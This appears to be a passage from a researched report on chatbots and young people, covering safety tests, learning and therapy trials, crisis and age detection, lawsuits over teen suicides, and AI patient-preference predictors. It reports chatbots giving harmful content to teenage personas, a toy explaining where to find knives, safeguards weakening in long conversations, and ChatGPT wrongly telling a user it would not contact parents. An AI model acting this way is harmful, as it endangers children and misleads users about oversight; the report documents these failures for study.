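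Common Sense Media campaigns to keep companion chatbots from minors, so it has a reason to stress the worst replies. But The Washington Post reviewed the Meta tests and independently confirmed many of the results, according to Torney. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, an academic test of two chatbots, had better results, including replies that discouraged an invented teenager from losing weight quickly. These chatbots still gave advice without asking for more information, and chatbots have missed illnesses in adults for the same reason.

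By late 2025 the leading chatbots had improved at handling explicit statements about suicide. But when Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that November, it found that they still missed scattered signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis. The chatbots also became less safe as conversations grew longer. Testing a chatbot with one alarming message will miss part of the danger, because a teenager may mention poor sleep on Monday, a skipped meal on Tuesday and hearing voices on Friday.

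The percentages depend heavily on what testers type. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got harmful content 44% of the time when it posed as a 13-year-old who was harming herself. That figure can't be applied to children's conversations in general, since most children ask about homework or games, or even to children who are harming themselves, who may ask more vaguely or give up sooner. The tests prove that dangerous replies were possible, and often easy to obtain, in 2025, but companies have released many new models since.

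### Talking toys

Chatbots built into toys can reach children too young to type. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested toys that use AI to hold conversations. The toys' safeguards generally worked at first but weakened in longer conversations. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales after the report.

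The testers were adults who deliberately pushed the toys' limits. A four-year-old is unlikely to raise some of the subjects they did, but may well ask where to find matches. Young children also cannot read a warning on a box, and they have more reason to treat a soft toy with a voice and a name as a companion than they do a screen. The test does not show whether children who own such toys become more attached to them than to ordinary dolls, or talk less to their parents.

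### Learning with and without a tutor's restraint

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from studies of the youngest children. Ying Xu, an education researcher now at Harvard, studies software that talks with children while they read or watch a programme. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension* (2022), Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a talking device. The adult or device either asked questions along the way or just read the story.

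Children understood the story better when the reader asked questions, and they benefited about as much from the device as from the adult. They also said more about the story and less about other things. The researchers had planned the device's questions around that story, so it was safer than a modern chatbot, which can move to other subjects, but also more limited. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of tool helps with a single story. It does not show that a child who reads with a device every night will speak better a year later, or that a device can replace a parent at bedtime.

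A general chatbot can improve teenagers' schoolwork while reducing what they learn. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with maths practice problems. Some classes used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version instructed to give teacher-designed hints without revealing the answer. The rest had only their books and notes.

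| Help during practice | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer, so they got less practice at the thinking the exam required. The tutoring version avoided this harm but did not raise exam scores either. A parent or teacher who looked only at the practice work would have thought both versions were a great success. Medical trainees who rely on AI face the same risk.

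Both experiments tested software that researchers had designed for a lesson against a clear alternative, and measured what children could do afterwards. A teenager who asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis at home may learn a lot or may copy the answer, and neither experiment shows which is more common.

### Help for young people in distress

Purpose-built therapy chatbots seem to help some young people. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled trials with adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced distress overall. Retrieval chatbots, which choose from prewritten replies, were the most reliable. They may seem stilted, but their designers can read every reply before a child does. Generative chatbots, which compose each reply as ChatGPT does, showed promise but gave more variable results.

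The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot enrolled only adults. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental-health care, cites this 2025 study of Therabot by Heinz and colleagues, which included 210 people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the others were on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among Therabot users, and by much less among people on the waiting list.

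Therabot's developers had trained it on conversations that followed established therapy methods, and staff monitored its exchanges so they could step in. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how well an unsupervised companion app would work, and it doesn't show how Therabot would do with a 13-year-old, who may describe feelings less clearly and may need a parent's involvement. Comparing the software with a waiting list shows only that it was better than waiting, not that it was as good as a therapist.

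Even a well-designed tool helps only if young people use it. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial in Japan of a therapy chatbot for young people waiting to see a psychiatrist. The researchers had to end the trial early. Whether such a chatbot helps children on waiting lists remains an important open question, since they are among those with the most to gain.

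PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) describes a study of Americans aged 18 to 24, about a third of whom had used general chatbots for help with their mental health. Those who had were more likely than the others to have significant depression or anxiety, as one would expect of people seeking help. They were also more likely to turn to friends or family, and no less likely to see a professional. The study gives no sign that chatbots kept them from other people, although people willing to ask a chatbot for help may be more willing to ask anyone.

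The main reasons they gave were that a chatbot is always available and that they felt less judged. Teenagers may have stronger reasons, because many cannot see a therapist without an adult's help. *Debate* argues that software should give young people some useful support in the moment and help them reach a human being. Repeatedly sending a boy to a service he cannot use may protect the company more than it helps him.

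Teenagers report both help and harm from chatbots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and sorted them into 53 topics. Some described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, while others described dependence and trouble with school or friends. People who post about chatbots probably have stronger feelings about them than most users do, so the posts are better evidence of the effects chatbots can have than of how common those effects are.

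### How to separate harm from earlier distress

A convincing study would recruit teenagers who already use a companion chatbot and measure their loneliness, sleep and time with friends. It would then randomly assign half to keep their usual companion and half to use one that answers the same questions but claims no feelings, does not flatter, and encourages them to see friends. If the group with the usual companion became lonelier than the other over six months, the companion's design would be the likely cause. If the groups stayed alike, but teenagers in both used the chatbot more after bad weeks, distress would better explain the link between chatbot use and loneliness.

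A third group with no chatbot would show whether even the plainer version does harm or good. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, comparing a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no treatment in 185 adults. Researchers would need about 2,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 32% to 28% in the share who are very lonely. Staff would also have to watch for emergencies, which might make the companion safer than it is in ordinary use.

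New laws offer a cheaper test. New York will restrict companion features for minors from January 2027, so researchers could survey teenagers there and in similar states before and after that date. They would then calculate:

effect = (change in New York) − (change in the other states)

If the share of teenagers with high loneliness fell by four percentage points in New York and by one point elsewhere, the law's estimated effect would be a three-point fall. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected teenagers everywhere, such as a new game or a bad winter. But it works only if teenagers in the other states keep the features that New York removes. If companies change their chatbots nationwide because that is easier, there will be no comparison group.

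Neither method would measure the rarest and worst outcomes well. If a chatbot contributed to one death per 100,000 young users, a trial with 6,000 teenagers would almost certainly record none. To find such cases, companies would have to share records of dangerous conversations, and investigators would have to examine each one.

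## Whether safeguards recognise a child and a crisis

To protect a suicidal 14-year-old, a chatbot company must work out that the user is a child, notice the danger, and get the child help. Chatbots have become better at responding to explicit talk of suicide, but they have been less successful at recognising children and bringing in another person. In tests, ChatGPT kept treating accounts as adult after the user claimed to be 13, and families allege in court that chatbots registered their children's distress without alerting anyone who could help.

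### From sign-up to an alert

OpenAI has published enough about ChatGPT's safeguards to trace them in order:

1. ChatGPT asks new users for their age. Because children can lie, a model also predicts which accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses, including the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use. The company also considers the general topics a user discusses. When it is unsure, it applies the settings for teenagers.
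2. Adults whom the model mistakes for minors can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the pictures.
3. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, look for signs of self-harm. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before anything happens.
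4. OpenAI has trained the chatbot to refer anyone who expresses suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. This applies at every age.
5. If a parent has linked an account to the teenager's, trained staff review serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating and may alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the alert describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent learns of it if the teenager does so.

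A parent therefore hears about a crisis only if several things go right:

share of crises that reach a parent = share of teenagers with linked accounts × share of crises detected × share that reviewers confirm

Even a very good detector can leave most parents uninformed if few teenagers have linked accounts. In a hypothetical case where 20% of teenagers have linked accounts, the classifier detects 90% of crises and reviewers confirm 90% of those, parents would hear about 16% of crises. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 18%, whereas doubling the number of linked accounts would raise it to 32%.

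### When age checks take children for adults

The best available figure for ChatGPT's age prediction comes from inside OpenAI. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure predates the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI launched in August 2026, and the system may have improved since.

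Even a fairly low error rate affects many people. If 100,000 of a million accounts belonged to minors, an error rate of 12% would put 12,000 children in the adult version. If the system also mistook 5% of the adults for minors, a rate assumed here for illustration, 45,000 adults would be in the teenage version, making up about a third of its accounts. They would have to accept the restrictions or send Persona a selfie or an ID. OpenAI could catch more children by treating more doubtful accounts as teenage, but more adults would then face that choice.

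Persona's age checks do little to catch children whom the model misclassifies as adults. OpenAI mainly offers the checks to adults who want to leave the teenage version, so a misclassified 13-year-old may never have to show their face or an ID.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT would recognise a child using an account registered to a 19-year-old. Over seven days, testers used several such accounts to send roughly 1,000 messages about middle-school homework, puberty, locker combinations and needing a lift from their parents. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot's reply mentioned that age. A parent who saw such a reply might wrongly assume that the teenage protections were on.

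The test is weaker evidence about children who have used an account for months, because the model relies on behaviour over time and a week may not provide enough data. But a company doesn't need months of data to act on a user's statement that she is 13.

Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, but the following month reporters for CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025) found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version. Common Sense Media (2026) criticised xAI's chatbot Grok for failing to identify users under 18.

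Companies can check users' ages on a very large scale when a law requires it. Meta recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia that it believed belonged to children under 16, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain*. That figure does not measure how many children Meta missed or how many older users it blocked by mistake.

### Why most alarms can be false

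In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be quite different. The estimate also depends on how well OpenAI detects such conversations, and some people in danger never say so.

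Suppose that 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, are in crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other users. Both detector rates are assumptions, because OpenAI has not published either rate for its own detector.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not in crisis | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

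Only about 12% of the alarms (1,350 of 11,335) are right, because so few users are in crisis. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers passed on 90% of the real crises and 5% of the false alarms, 1,215 real alerts and about 500 false ones would remain, so 71% of the alerts passed on would be correct. But the reviewers would have dismissed 135 people in crisis, bringing the total missed to 285. They would also have to read more than 11,000 flagged conversations for every million users, and tired reviewers might be less accurate.

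Detectors that score every message have a further difficulty, because each message is another chance for a mistake. If the false-alarm rate per message is *f* and errors are independent, the chance that somebody who sends *n* messages sets off at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless messages, a teenager who sends 1,000 of them has a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once. This assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they are not. A girl who writes horror stories may set off the detector every week while her brother never does. A detector that considers the whole conversation can avoid some of these mistakes and may also spot danger that no single message reveals.

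Schools have used monitoring software for years. Gaggle, an American company, scans what pupils write on school accounts and warns staff about possible self-harm or violence. In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

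About a third of Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence were therefore worth attention, compared with 12% in the example. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Gaggle looks for several kinds of danger and its staff review material before contacting a school. The Lawrence records also cannot be used to measure the software's sensitivity, because they do not show how many pupils in danger it missed.

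### When the software registers danger and nobody steps in

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected that their 16-year-old son was in danger. According to their complaint, he mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm (Fortune, 2025). Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, according to the complaint as quoted by Tech Policy Press.

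If those figures are right, even a company that ignored every score below 90% would have had 23 warnings, so the software's sensitivity wasn't the main problem. But after his death, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described human review only for users who planned to hurt others. The company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy, and it had not yet introduced alerts to parents.

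The family alleges that ChatGPT often failed to offer crisis resources and gave Adam information that helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Both sides could be right about the referrals, since the chatbot could have recommended help 100 times and still failed to do so on many other occasions. A hundred referrals would also mean that the chatbot kept recommending help even though this was not bringing in another person.

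Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. CBS reporters read more than 300 pages of her conversations with a character called Hero and found that she had told it 55 times that she felt suicidal. *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026) reports that the chatbot gave her pep talks but never directed her to crisis support.

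Her parents' lawsuit also alleges that the company failed to flag her plans, tell her parents or contact the authorities, according to BOOM's *Character.AI Faces Lawsuits Linking Chatbots to Teen Harm*. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* quotes a reply in which the chatbot told her not to think that way and said they had to work through it "together, you and I". The reply addressed what she had written, but it offered her more conversation with the chatbot when she needed help from a person.

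Her parents told CBS that they had carefully monitored her online life but had never heard of the app, and her mother thought she was texting friends. Parental controls would not have helped unless her parents had known which app to apply them to. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits from families, but the settlements do not establish that the allegations were true.

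Character.AI had added a link to mental-health resources by the time CBS tested it in December 2025. The link appeared when a reporter wrote about wanting to die, but the reporter could close it and keep chatting indefinitely. A link that users can close causes little trouble when it appears by mistake, but it may do very little for a child who has already decided not to call anyone.

A newer lawsuit concerns a boy who died after OpenAI had introduced parental alerts. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody warned them in the 23 days before his death. They also allege that ChatGPT had information showing he was 15. Knowing a user's age is not enough for OpenAI to send an alert, because it can write only to a parent whose account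 is linked.

### Long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short conversations than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI said this was because parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation gets longer. It also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so the system let through replies it should have blocked.

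In October, OpenAI reported better results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader rated 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also put its models' reliability above 95% in a set of long conversations. The company chose hard cases for these tests, so the 9% failure rate does not mean that 9% of real users in crisis received bad replies.

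OpenAI designed and marked the automated tests itself, but it also asked clinicians to compare the models. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about self-harm and suicide than the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the area they were rating, so some of a model's shortfall from a perfect score may reflect disagreement about what a chatbot should do.

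Because warning signs may be spread over several conversations, OpenAI began using "safety summaries" in May 2026. A separate model writes these short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spread the warning signs across conversations. It does not give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

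### What changed for teenagers in August 2026

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features and settings for users aged 13 to 17, not a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced more help with studying, reminders to take breaks, and alerts to parents about eating disorders. Updated rules also barred the chatbot from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it had feelings. Age prediction, parental controls and alerts about self-harm already existed.

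Common Sense Media ran the same tests before and after the launch, sending more than 4,000 messages in all. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance which of its mental-health messages called for a crisis resource. For those 201 messages, sent from accounts registered to 13-year-olds with linked parents, the replies changed as follows:

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
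|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, 77% of ChatGPT's replies to messages about suicide and self-harm named a hotline, down from 88%. Almost every reply to the 201 messages contained a question before the launch, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards. Such questions matter when a girl writes that a friend has sent a picture of a cut and said goodbye, because the right response depends on where the friend is and whether anybody is with her.

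The new settings may not have caused these changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. Its clinical reviewers also judged much of the advice sound, and found that ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or help a teenager hide it. More replies urged the teenager to tell a trusted adult, which may be more useful to some children than a telephone number.

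The alerts to parents performed worse. Testers created more than a dozen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers who openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. None of these conversations produced an alert. In tests that ran for weeks, parents' accounts received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first message that indicated a crisis. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of such a message.

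Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations, so a teenager's first disclosure may not trigger one. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, though a parent who links accounts after a frightening evening would reasonably expect them to work that night. Some test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. Four alerts are too few to establish what triggers them.

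Common Sense Media found faster alerts in some mental-health apps designed for teenagers, where a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so their staff can check each case more easily.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

A missed crisis can end in a death, which is why OpenAI accepts some false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) argues that it is better to alert a parent unnecessarily than to stay silent. Whether that is right depends on what the alarm sets in motion. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *B* is the benefit of acting on a real one and *C* is the harm of acting on a false one, acting does more good than harm when:

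p × B > (1 − p) × C

With the 12% from the example, *B* must be at least 7.4 times *C*. Showing a helpline number easily meets this test, because a teenager who doesn't need it can ignore it. But teenagers who see too many referrals may start to ignore them all. In a Common Sense Media test, ChatGPT supplied a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that the organisation's experts thought didn't need one.

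A false alert to a parent does more harm, because a boy who was writing a sad song may have to explain himself to frightened parents, and may stop confiding in them or in anyone else. Calling the police to his home could do even more harm, so it requires stronger evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI was working out when it might contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and the company could not reach a parent.

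The calculation changes if the parent is the source of the danger. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers was Amara, a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The organisation counted the lack of an alert as a failure in her case too. For a real girl in her position, an accurate alert to her father might be worse than none, because *B* could be negative, and making the detector more accurate would not help her.

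A reviewer who reads such a conversation could decide not to write to the father, but then somebody else must help the girl. OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Its Trusted Contact feature lets users choose a person the company may notify about a serious suicide concern, but only adults can use it. In 2025, the company considered letting teenagers name an emergency contact with their parents' oversight, which could give the father control over the choice.

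Teenagers also need to know who may find out what they tell a chatbot. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. A girl with a violent father might reveal much more after reading that. If the chatbot told her that a parent might be alerted, she might say nothing, and the software would be less likely to recognise the crisis.

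Gaggle's alerts go to school staff, who may know the family and can decide whether to call a parent, a counsellor or child-protection services. Staff can also misjudge the family, and if an alert arrives at two in the morning, they may not act on it until school opens.

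## Why a correct answer may not be enough in personal decisions

A chatbot that correctly recognises a girl's crisis can still harm her by alerting a violent father. In many medical decisions, software might likewise predict the result of every treatment correctly and still recommend the wrong one, because the right choice depends on what the patient cares about.

### Whose goal the software pursues

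Suppose that a woman with cancer can expect to live 24 months with a harsh treatment or 18 months with a mild one. If a month of severe side effects is worth only a fraction *q* of an ordinary month to her, the harsh treatment suits her better only if:

24 × q > 18, so q > 0.75

Researchers can estimate the 24 and the 18 by following past patients, but they can't find her *q* that way. Two women with the same tumour can choose different values without either being mistaken. One who wants to see her daughter finish school may put it at 0.9, and one who wants to spend her last summer walking in the hills may put it at 0.5.

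Software that ranks treatments by length of life in effect sets *q* to 1 for everybody. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this objection in 2019 to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for doctors. A doctor could still ask about the patient's wishes after reading the list, but McDougall argued that the patient would then be reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's goal. Doctor and patient might also take the ranking for a medical fact and miss the value judgement in it.

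Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall had confused advice with decisions and overlooked how far machine learning could tailor care to the individual. The distinction between advice and decisions is weaker in practice, since doctors often accept advice they should have questioned. Di Nucci and McDougall mostly agree on tailoring, though. McDougall wanted software that first collects the patient's goals and then ranks treatments by them, which in the example means collecting information about *q*. Many doctors never ask about these goals, so software that collected them could improve on ordinary care.

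Telling a language model what the patient values changes its advice, though perhaps not by enough. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases based on notes about American patients with public insurance, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Basu either left out the patient's preferences or added one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length. Each model then rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

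When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A clinic choosing between these products may therefore be choosing a general attitude to treatment without knowing it. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering did not make it more responsive to them.

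A small shift is not always a failure, since a man who dislikes hospitals may still need an urgent heart test. The experiment was tiny, and companies have since replaced these models. Still, the result gives patients and doctors reason not to assume that advice reflects the patient's values just because it mentions them.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and whose brain went without oxygen. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions and cannot be asked what she wants, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

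In much of the world, the person who decides for an incapacitated patient, usually a relative, must try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this substituted judgement. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their relatives separately guessed the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that the 16 studies covered 2,595 pairs and that relatives were right about 68% of the time. Relatives chosen by the patient did no better than those appointed by law. Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either, and several studies found doctors even less accurate.

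Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In scenarios where the rule could be compared with relatives, it was right 78.5% of the time and they were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

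The rule was as accurate as the relatives without knowing anything about the individual, but its mistakes all affect people whose wishes differ from the majority's. In one American survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority would be wrong about everyone in the other 25%, some of whom may hold religious beliefs that make life support very important to them. A sister who knows about those beliefs could get the answer right.

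In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed tool, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, experiences and wishes in various medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would want. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe three roles Rid and Wendler had in mind for it. The prediction could inform a discussion, decide the matter unless the relative objects, or decide the matter unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values.

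Earp and colleagues propose predicting what a patient would choose from data about that patient rather than about the average person. They would further train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers, ideally with permission given in advance. Doctors and relatives could then consult this "digital psychological twin" about a decision. The model would also estimate how sure the patient would have been and how much the patient would have wanted the family involved.

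### Results so far

Starke and colleagues built the first predictor of patients' preferences to use machine learning, though it did not use a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes how they used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third used more personal information. All three predicted the person's choice more accurately than their partner did, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

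This is a real improvement over relatives, but only on a single yes-or-no question. Accuracy on such questions can also make a predictor look better than it is. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time. In NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a team in Singapore reports a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The two results come from different tests, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which design is better.

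A predictor of this quality would help less in a dispute than its accuracy suggests. Suppose that a relative is right 68% of the time and the software 70.6%, that their mistakes are independent, and that the patient was equally likely to want treatment or refuse it. If the two agree, the chance that they are right is:

(0.68 × 0.706) / (0.68 × 0.706 + 0.32 × 0.294) ≈ 84%

If they disagree, the chance that the software is right is:

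(0.32 × 0.706) / (0.32 × 0.706 + 0.68 × 0.294) ≈ 53%

A daughter can feel considerably more confident if the prediction matches her judgement, but if it doesn't, she learns that the odds of her being right are close to even. The software would be more useful for S, because her husband's and parents' opposite guesses roughly cancel out, but it would still be wrong in about three out of ten such cases.

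No test can fully establish how accurate these tools are. Researchers can compare predictions with what healthy people say they would want, but people often change their minds when they fall ill, and an unconscious patient cannot say whether a prediction is right. The same problem affects the 68% figure for relatives.

In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) found no patient preference predictor in clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. They attribute this more to the predictors' design than to ethical concerns. Most proposed predictors would provide a few general preferences for use in any setting, but an intensive-care team treating a severe brain injury has to make a series of urgent decisions as the patient's outlook changes.

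### Whether a prediction can stand in for a choice

Funer and Hempeler object that even a perfect prediction would not be the patient's decision. A woman who writes an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would accept or refuse, has thought about the question and exercised her right to decide. If a model correctly predicts the same answer from her emails, the prediction is only information about her. By the same reasoning, a government could not replace an election with a very accurate poll.

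Whether a correct answer is enough depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, the patient's own act of deciding, from autonomy as authenticity, care that fits the patient's preferences. Predicting what a patient would want can serve only authenticity. The same is true of a husband's guess about his wife's wishes, which doctors already rely on.

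In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that a directive should take priority and offer their model for patients who left none. They also welcome another group's suggestion that the model draft a directive while the person is still well. The person could then correct and approve the draft, which would make it their own choice rather than a prediction. This seems the most promising use of the technology, provided that people read the draft carefully, but doctors often fail to do so when they review AI drafts.

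In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) raises a different objection to the personalised version. If the patient once wrote clearly about life support, the family should read what she wrote and consider when she wrote it and whether she was joking. Training a model on the message strips away that context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model uses patterns from the general population and expresses them in her style, which her family could easily mistake for her own opinion.

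Marchegiani would instead have software search the patient's messages and show the relevant ones word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Relatives could check these messages, which they can't do with a model's answer. But treating evidence as either clear or absent is a little too simple. A man may have left hundreds of small clues, about how he coped with an injury or what he thought of his uncle's last months, none of which settles the matter alone. A model might combine them better than a tired family could, but tests would need to show that it really used them.

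Relatives may also have a claim to take part in the decision, however accurate an algorithm is. They will live with the outcome, and many patients care about how it affects them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using an algorithm to predict the patient's wishes, but participants wanted relatives to control how doctors used it. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities. The five who would not use one said they had decided by what was best for the patient, which a prediction of the patient's wishes would not have shown.

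Not all patients want their families to decide. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only about 22% still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. Some would prefer to spare a husband or daughter the burden of deciding. But an algorithm that predicts the patient's wishes could add to that burden if a son who overrules it spends years wondering whether it was right. Unless the patient has asked for the prediction to be binding, using it to inform the family's discussion better respects both patients who want their family to decide and those who don't.

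### What a renewal can leave out

Most medical decisions are routine and made while the patient is awake. In Utah's trials, software handles renewals of birth control and antidepressants, currently with a doctor's approval. A renewal can be correct by every guideline even if no one asked a question the patient would have liked someone to ask.

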